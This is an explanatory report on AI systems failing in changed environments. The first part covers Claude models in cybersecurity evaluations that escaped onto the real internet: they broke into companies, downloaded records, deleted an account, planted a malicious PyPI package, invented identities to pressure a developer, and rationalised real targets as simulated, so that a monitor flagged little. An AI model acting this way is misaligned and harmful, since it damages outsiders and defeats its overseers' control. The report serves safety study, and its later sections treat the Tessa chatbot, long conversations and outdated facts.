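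An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not list the systems in the exercise or limit where the model could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, and neither knew. The table is based on Anthropic's fuller assessment of 9 September.

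| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded users' records and deleted an account | It lost access |
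| Claude Mythos 5 | It decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software | 15 outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

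The requirement (R) was to measure hacking ability without hurting anyone. The specification (S), as far as the prompt gave one, was to retrieve the flag by any method that worked. The environment assumption (W) was that every machine Claude could reach belonged to the exercise.

The package did little harm because of other people's precautions. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them, and PyPI removed the package within an hour.

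Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the attacks while they were happening. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that it reached had not noticed anything either. The search missed some records, so the fourth incident, from January, was not found until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of other tests and training runs and found no further case as serious.

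OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke out of a sealed environment and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had left the internet open on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known real-world harm.

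### Two diagnoses, six weeks apart

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the real systems they encountered were simulated. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target does not prove that a model has left the simulation. But Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

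Critics outside Anthropic objected that the company relied on the models' own accounts of what they believed. These accounts came from the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, which can leave out or misstate what drives the action. The critics suspected that the models had adopted whichever belief allowed them to finish the task. Mythos 5, for example, had treated the year on the system clock, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged, although it really was 2026. The critics were also not much reassured that the newest model had stopped by itself, because it had first scanned about 9,000 addresses and broken into a company. They argued that results from three models on three different tasks could not show that newer models behave better. Others were more sympathetic and thought that a model that mistook real systems for a test would be easier to guard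 against than one that recognized them as real and attacked them anyway.

Anthropic later moved closer to the critics' position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, described "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In it, Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. On 9 September, it withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed because it had based them only on the models' own statements.

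| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The open connection and the false briefing | The same, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| The models' belief in a simulation | Sincere, and arguably reasonable | Biased, and perhaps not entirely sincere |
| Evidence | The records of the runs | Replays with edited evidence, follow-up questions and readings of the models' internal activity |
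| The model that stopped | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |

Anthropic uses *biased reasoning* to mean interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and *recklessness* to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they did.

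METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but does not appear to have published its findings. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers have the same access to internal systems as Anthropic employees. A separate METR review from October was much more limited. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written in August, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Most of the evidence on the four incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic, which built the models, though it has published the Mythos 5 record for others to analyse.

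### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the internet around the 30th of its nearly 1,900 actions and soon decided to plant the package. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, but never tested this systematically.

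To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from its run, alone, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three of them, about 1 percent, as signs of the real internet. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

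The comparison is a little unfair to the original. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, but nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. Still, leaving out the outputs on which Mythos 5 took no position raises its figure only to about 1.5 percent. A more serious difference is that Mythos 5 had read the briefing, which gave it a legitimate reason to lean towards "simulated", and the copies had not.

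Anthropic therefore also tested how the model's behaviour depended on the evidence. It went back to a chosen point in the run, edited the latest output and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs of a real system raised the rate at which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, with or without the added signs. In one replay, it wrote that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

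When Anthropic inserted a blunter message, stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 percent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. The first diagnosis was therefore partly right, since the model's behaviour did depend on whether it thought its targets were real, but hints that it could explain away did not change its actions.

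Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when this reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55 percent when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40 percent when it had taken three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started it, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal model runs.

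The model's answers to follow-up questions fit this explanation. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of its answers soon after it chose its plan. The rate fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence of a real internet had grown. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time, instead of 13, when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

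All of these methods have limits. The wording of a question changes the answers. A model in a replay starts from a record of its own earlier misconduct and may continue it, and the inserted text may seem odd to it. Other models graded most of the results, and staff could not check every grade, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It puts least weight on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, such a tool described the surroundings as real, but these tools can produce false descriptions.

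### Different mistakes in the other models

Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. When asked at various points, it said that the company was real in 89 percent of its answers and that it had permission in 75 percent. It had assumed that anything with the right name that could be reached from the exercise's network was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that nobody had.

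In the replays, Opus 4.7 went on interacting with the company's systems in 69 percent of cases. Making the company look more real lowered this only to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23 percent, and most of those interactions were harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped the interactions completely.

The internal research model did test whether the internet was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on the question and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Copies of the model judged that 66 percent of the evidence from this stage pointed to the real internet, but the model itself had interpreted only 31 percent that way. It later recognised a company's name and stopped, which had made Anthropic cautiously optimistic in July. When Anthropic replayed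 that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases.

That figure is hard to extrapolate. If every ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions all depended on the same wrong belief, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

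The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed the outside machines were part of the exercise and only briefly considered that they might not be. A belief that they were in a simulation could therefore explain the models' behavior in at most two of the four incidents.

### Repeating the test with other models

A handful of runs is too few to estimate how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. A second test used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment it was working in.

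| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the fall from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5 to roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the still older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were at 21 and 22 percent. In the security exercise, the newer models did better than Mythos 5, which was unusually bad, but no better than the models before it. They may not be worse than those older models either, because if Anthropic ran the exercise 150 times with each model, a gap of about ten points is close to what chance could produce. The sandbox test gives much better evidence of progress.

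The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated auditor, itself a model, was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often agents meet impossible tasks of this kind in practice. The models also did severe harm only after writing that at least some of what they were dealing with was fake, which was true because the exercise was simulated. Anthropic cannot remove this problem by making the simulation more realistic, because such statements would still be true.

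A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the AISI exercise, but disagree on whether newer models did better because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In Anthropic's own exercise, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the situation was simulated. This counts somewhat against evaluation awareness as the explanation, but it again relies on what the models wrote.

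### Where the bias may have come from

Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is probably simulated" during training is usually right. It may carry this habit over to the real internet. If so, the open connection was an out-of-distribution input. In some flawed training tasks with no intended solution available, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or used a colleague's payment card and justified this by saying that the website was not real. Such episodes were rare and became rarer during training, so Anthropic does not think training consistently rewarded them. Anthropic found no single root cause.

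Anthropic did find one decision that it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Staff feared that these exercises made the model lazy. They found the second version, trained without them, much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a midway point with a wider set of such exercises. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored 4.1.

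### When an agent should doubt its briefing

An agent has good reason to believe its briefing at first, since the people who wrote it usually know more about the situation. How quickly the agent should change its mind depends on how often such briefings are wrong and how strong the contrary evidence is.

Suppose that one briefing in 1,000 wrongly states that there is no internet access. The odds that the internet is real then start at 1 to 999. Suppose also that each new sign, such as a working public website, is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After *n* independent signs,

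odds that the internet is real = 2ⁿ / 999

Ten signs make the odds about even, and 17 make them about 131 to 1. Actual signs are not independent, since a designer who copied one website may well have copied others, and each sign is weaker evidence if the exercise is very realistic. But Mythos 5 met new evidence over hundreds of actions. For example, 15 strangers' machines installed its package, and it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. An agent that explains every sign as part of the simulation will never revise its odds.

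Whether an agent should continue also depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. When Anthropic paused the run at action 81 and asked for a probability, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent and pointed out that the step was only registering an account. At 5 percent, continuing makes sense only if a real attack would be less than 19 times as bad as abandoning a harmless exercise, and at 1 percent, less than 99 times as bad. If the agent abandons an exercise, Anthropic loses one run among many thousands, while a malicious package in a public repository can reach anyone who installs it, so even the lower estimate seems reason enough to stop and ask.

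This suggests that an agent should check its briefing before doing something that would seriously harm outsiders if the briefing were wrong, but need not question it at every step. A stricter rule would cause many false alarms. An agent that gave up whenever its surroundings looked realistic would be useless in a realistic test, and Anthropic's worry about laziness shows that users notice this problem.

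An agent also needs a way to act on its doubts. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and offered it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. The original tests had no such command, though it would have been easy to provide.

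It is hard to say whether the models violated their specification, because the prompt told them to attack and set no boundary. Anthropic had also never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution in scope, so its tests gave no firm basis for predicting how the models would behave. The early Opus 4.6 comes closest to causing harm without a fault in the model, since it recognised that its task was impossible and tried to stop. Mythos 5 is the furthest from that, since it wrote down the rule against a real upload and then argued that the rule did not apply. The false briefing exposed a flaw that Mythos 5 already had.

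A model that monitors another can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads agents' records after the fact, and it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The backup unit on Ariane 5 likewise shared the false assumption of the primary unit. On the internal model's run, by contrast, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm, and it did not flag the actions on their own.

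### Isolation and a stated scope

Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents and, like a hard trading limit, would have worked whatever the models believed. Anthropic thought the tests were already isolated, so it mainly lacked a check. The obvious check, trying to open a public web page from the model's own machine, would probably have exposed the problem only in the Opus 4.7 environment, because the other models reached the internet through their targets or with credentials they found during the exercise. A useful check has to cover every machine and account that a model might take over. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and, under close supervision, to let the model try to escape.

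It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable. In two of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after its target became unreachable.

Anthropic now wants prompts to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In Jackson and Zave's terms, the claim belongs to W and the instruction to S. A model that discovers the claim is false still has no rule against using the connection, whereas the instruction applies whether or not the connection is open.

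In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. Its later experiments make this less certain. Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder after only three turns, and its runs lasted for hundreds of turns. That test may be too pessimistic, because it began when the model was already pursuing its plan, and a rule stated at the start might have kept it from choosing that plan. But the simulated exercise did state a scope, and Mythos 5 still did severe harm in 82 percent of runs. A stated scope would probably have been enough for Opus 4.7, which responded strongly to signs that it lacked permission, but operators might have had to repeat the reminder to Mythos 5 at every turn.

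Another suggestion, from outside the company, is to require a model, before any attack, to contact a server that always replies that it is on the public internet. Mythos 5's response to the blunt message suggests that this could help, though a model focused on finishing its task could dismiss the reply as part of the simulation.

Some agents need internet access, and AISI had left it open so that its agents could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it invented identities to pressure a volunteer developer to accept malicious code. False statements about internet access therefore cannot fully explain such behaviour. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from outsiders because it had not been clear that a model with alignment training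 needed that instruction. It now plans to place detailed restrictions on network access and use monitors that can block actions as they happen.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases of the same problem from Anthropic's own work, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four incidents.

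## Chat models whose users, conversations or facts have changed

A chat model often starts with hardly any description of its surroundings, whereas the Claude models in the security tests started with a false one. It usually cannot identify who is typing, and its developers may have tested it mostly on short exchanges and on facts that were true at the time. The users, the length of their conversations and the facts can all change while the model stays the same.

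### Tessa and the people who used it

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa, a rule-based chatbot for preventing eating disorders in adult women at risk of developing one. A rule-based chatbot chooses its replies from text that people wrote in advance. Tessa took each user through a course of eight conversations of about ten minutes each.

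Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues tested this course in a randomised trial. They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to Tessa or to a waiting list, and followed them for six months. The women's mean age was 21, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*. Those who used Tessa became slightly less worried about their weight and shape, and there were signs that fewer of them developed a disorder. The trial did not test Tessa on people who already had an eating disorder and wanted help.

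The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. In March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline after more than 20 years and begin to "pivot" to automated help from Tessa, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA cited rising call numbers, long waits and legal liability, while former workers called the move anti-union. Thompson later said people had conflated two separate decisions. She also told WIRED that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The closure still gave people who would have called the helpline a reason to try Tessa.

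Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tried Tessa that May. The chatbot told her how much weight she could lose each week and how far to cut her calories. Jamie Drago, who works for a treatment company, showed the Daily Dot similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

The charity, the vendor and the researchers disagree about how this happened. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa for NEDA. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said a 2022 upgrade had added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which uses generative AI to write new replies, and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had used only prewritten replies because AI was not ready for these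 users.

They also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, showed NEDA that Tessa was telling her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said the advice was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, somebody had by then added to the script the researchers had tested.

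The original program may also have been less predictable than "rule-based" suggests. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that it included a proprietary AI algorithm. The program replied "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends.

If the generative feature produced the weight-loss advice, as NEDA maintains, the case is a poor example of harm from a system that behaved as specified, because the software had changed since the trial and its replies broke NEDA's policy. But the feature may have done what Cass intended and become harmful only when it reached people with eating disorders, much as Ariane 4's software became harmful on a faster rocket. According to Futurism, NEDA says Cass added generative AI to all its products. Losing weight gradually is common advice for the general public, and Maxwell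 herself said it "might sound benign to the general listener". Still, Cass knew whom Tessa served, so it had good reason to check that the feature was suitable for them.

The closure of the helpline fits the category better, at least in principle, because a course for women at risk can follow its script perfectly and still fail someone in crisis. Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, told KFF Health News that she asked Tessa some of the questions she often heard from callers and got links that were "completely unrelated". But she tried it after the upgrade, so the poor answers may not have come from the original script. None of these reports describes a former caller who was harmed this way.

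NEDA could have noticed the problem without any technical monitoring. After Ostroff's complaint, it had the snack advice removed. It would have done better to ask the live chatbot a few dozen questions about dieting and repeat them after every update. Drago was shocked that nobody at NEDA had expected people with food problems to ask for diet advice.

### Longer conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how long a conversation has to be before this happens, or how often it does.

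Such an answer violates the specification, because OpenAI's written policy applies to every message, however long the conversation. Longer conversations are still a change in the environment that exposes the weakness, because short tests predict the model's behaviour only in short conversations.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much a model's performance depends on receiving its instructions all at once. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: whole, as a list of all the pieces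 in one message, and one piece at a time. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment, show the pattern.

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time | Relative loss, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
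| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across all models and tasks. But it barely fell when a model received the pieces together, so the splitting had not lost much information.

Laban and colleagues also separated a model's ability from its consistency. From the ten scores for each instruction, they calculated

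aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Spreading an instruction over several messages lowered the models' aptitude by 16 percent on average and more than doubled their unreliability. They could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. They tended to guess at missing details, answer in full too early, and keep relying on that answer after the user had supplied the facts that made it wrong. Two messages were enough to cause the effect. Repeating all earlier information in every message helped only somewhat, raising GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the whole instruction came in one message.

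Newer models do better but still lose accuracy. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) found an average loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models, although GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy on code. When the user first proposed a change to the task, accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points if the user then confirmed the change and 8.1 if the user dropped it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and three other models on arithmetic problems fell steadily as the user changed the request more often.

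Other tests found smaller losses. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the grading model had no access to evidence from earlier in the conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) gave ten models access to a collection of documents. The models' scores still fell by 11.7 percent when a question arrived in stages, because either the search or the model did not retain the earlier clues.

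These experiments mostly use simulated users and tasks with a correct answer, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, although this may be because follow-up questions are harder. None of these studies directly measures whether safeguards weaken.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *DelusionEval*. They obtained chat records from 18 people who said that chatbots had contributed to delusions or other psychological harm. They gave various models the conversation up to a certain message and had another model judge the reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time with up to 20 messages of history, and 41.1 percent of the time with 350 earlier messages added. The judging model agreed with human labels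 only about 78 percent of the time, and 18 people cannot represent all users. Still, the comparison keeps the final messages the same, so it is fairly good evidence that the length of a conversation affects the replies.

A long conversation history can make some models less safe, but not all. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote a 116-turn dialogue between a chatbot and a fictional user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. They tested five models with none of this dialogue, the first 50 turns, or all of it, and people rated the replies. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly.

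These results are compatible with those from DelusionEval, because a long history gives a model both more evidence that the user is unwell and more examples of earlier replies that encouraged the delusion. Which has more influence probably depends on the model's training and on how obvious the warning signs are. The fictional user's decline was easy to see in the full dialogue, but real conversations may be more ambiguous.

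The newest models with published results are in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks replies for undesirable social behaviour such as flattery. In continued conversations, Grok 4.7 failed 20.1 percent of the checks and GPT-6 Astra 24.0 percent. All 15 models tested on both opening messages and continued conversations failed at least one check in a larger share of the conversations, partly because a conversation contains more replies and so more chances to fail.

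### Facts that go out of date

Suppose a model finishes training in January. In March, a drug regulator warns that a common painkiller is dangerous in combination with a certain blood pressure medicine. In April, a patient asks the model whether she can take both, and it says yes. In January this was the best answer available, and the model would have passed a test on it. Similarly, a tenant can lose a case by relying on the model for a notice period that a new law has shortened. A programmer can lose files by running a command the model suggests, because the latest version no longer backs them up before overwriting them.

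*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition. Let τ be the latest date in a model's training data and let *a*(*f*, *t*) be the correct answer to question *f* on date *t*. The fact has drifted if

*a*(*f*, τ) ≠ *a*(*f*, now)

Both sides of the condition describe the world, so it can become true overnight without any change in the model. The paper distinguishes recalling an answer that was once correct from inventing a false one. Only the first is a harm from a changed environment, and it is the clearest example among chat models.

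Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested whether models notice such changes and whether web search corrects their answers. They collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training, including 62 revisions to American drug labels, and included the date in every question. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, and six configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

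Without search, the models were only about as accurate as a coin toss at judging whether a statement was still true, even though they knew the date. They were right 46 to 58 percent of the time, excluding cases in which they declined to answer. With search, accuracy rose by 27 to 42 percentage points, and Luna reached 97.5 percent with OpenAI's own search tool.

Some answers were still outdated. In August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened no page and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. In 54 percent of its searches, Luna opened no page and answered from the short extracts in the search results. When the researchers gave all the models the same search results, 6.4 percent of answers based on extracts alone were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent when a model opened a page and cited it.

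That comparison does not prove that opening the page makes the difference, because models may open pages for some kinds of questions and skip them for others. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence, researchers asked three open-weight models about 50 athletes who had changed clubs, stating the old club each time. The table shows how often the models accepted the outdated statement.

| Model | No search | Search results, with pages to open | Current page already in the question |
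|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 23% | 2% |
| qwen3-8b | 2% | 33% | 16% |

Supplying the page removed nearly all errors for two models. Search made qwen3-8b far more likely to accept the old club, probably because outdated pages also appeared in the results. (Its low error rate without search is less impressive than it looks, since a model that rejected every statement would score perfectly here.) *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) also warns that outdated documents can override a model's correct answers.

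The researchers also looked at how strongly qwen3-8b favoured each club at successive stages of its computation. When it failed, it favoured the new club at first but switched to the old one near the end. The page had therefore influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer.

The tendency not to open pages is especially worrying for drug warnings. The search extracts contained the new information for only 5 of the 62 label changes (8 percent), compared with 72 percent of the athletes' transfers. A model that reads only extracts would rarely see a new warning, although the old label would not appear there either.

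Search also helps only if the model uses it. Luna searched every time in this experiment, but the questions were plainly about current facts. A patient who asks whether she can take two medicines together does not mention that the answer may have changed. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that models with search may fail to recognise such questions as time-sensitive. A company that offers medical answers could always supply the model with the current drug label, so that it does not rely on the model to decide when to search.

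### Why a chat model has no clear envelope

Waymo can list the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. Tessa's trial came close to defining similar limits by testing a course of eight short conversations with adult women at risk. A general chat model accepts any text from anyone on any subject, and the company that runs it usually wants it to. Its developers can list forbidden uses, but that list does not define the conditions in which the permitted uses are safe.

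Software can easily measure some of the relevant conditions, such as the number of messages in a conversation and the time since training ended. But chat models have no clear threshold like the Patriot's 20 hours of running time. Accuracy can fall as early as the second message, the effect of a long history differs between models, and most facts stay true for years after training while a few change the next day.

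The user's condition is harder to measure. Someone whose doctor recommended cutting calories may type the same question about it as someone with anorexia. A person may also be well when a conversation starts and in crisis weeks later.

The model can change as well. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same model service twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Even a carefully drawn operating envelope would be out of date if the company replaced the model without telling anyone, as NEDA says Cass did.

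### Estimating age, detecting distress and referring people to help

Instead of setting an envelope, companies try to recognise some of the users and conversations that need more caution. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would estimate whether a user is under 18 and, when in doubt, apply the stricter rules for minors. A teenager mistaken for an adult loses protection, while an adult mistaken for a teenager loses features or has to prove their age. Defaulting to the stricter rules makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. Maxwell was an adult, and a perfect age estimate would not have revealed her history.

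Detecting distress addresses the risk more directly. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models to recognise signs of suicidal intent, and separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) block some unsafe replies. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they rated its severity too low. According to The Decoder, it reported that October that the share of replies meeting its standards had risen from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional dependence. It also reported more than 95 percent reliability in long, difficult conversations.

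OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes another method. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent, but gave no starting rate. A rise from 40 to 60 percent would be a 50 percent improvement, and so would a rise from 60 to 90 percent, but the first would leave 40 percent of replies unsafe and the second 10 percent. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors about a person's state of mind.

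False alarms are hard to avoid because serious cases are rare. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Nicholls and colleagues note. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users:

700 × 0.90 = 630 correct flags

999,300 × 0.01 ≈ 9,993 false alarms

Only about one in 17 flagged people would be showing the signs. The detector would still miss 70 people per million users each week, or 63,000 among 900 million users.

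A false alarm does very little harm if a flag only makes ChatGPT's replies more careful. But if flags lead to calls to relatives or the police, thousands of mistaken calls would do real damage, and people might stop confiding in the chatbot. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes this conflict between privacy and assessing risk. In August 2025, OpenAI sent threats against other people to human reviewers, who could involve the police, but it did not report self-harm cases to the police.

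ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which requires no judgement about the user and may help someone who has lost track of time. But if the person returns to the same conversation an hour later, the history is still there, and in the DelusionEval comparison the history made the replies worse. Laban's team recommends starting a new conversation with a summary of what the user wants. That is sensible for a coding task, but for a person in distress it could also remove the warning signs, unless something like a safety summary carries them over.

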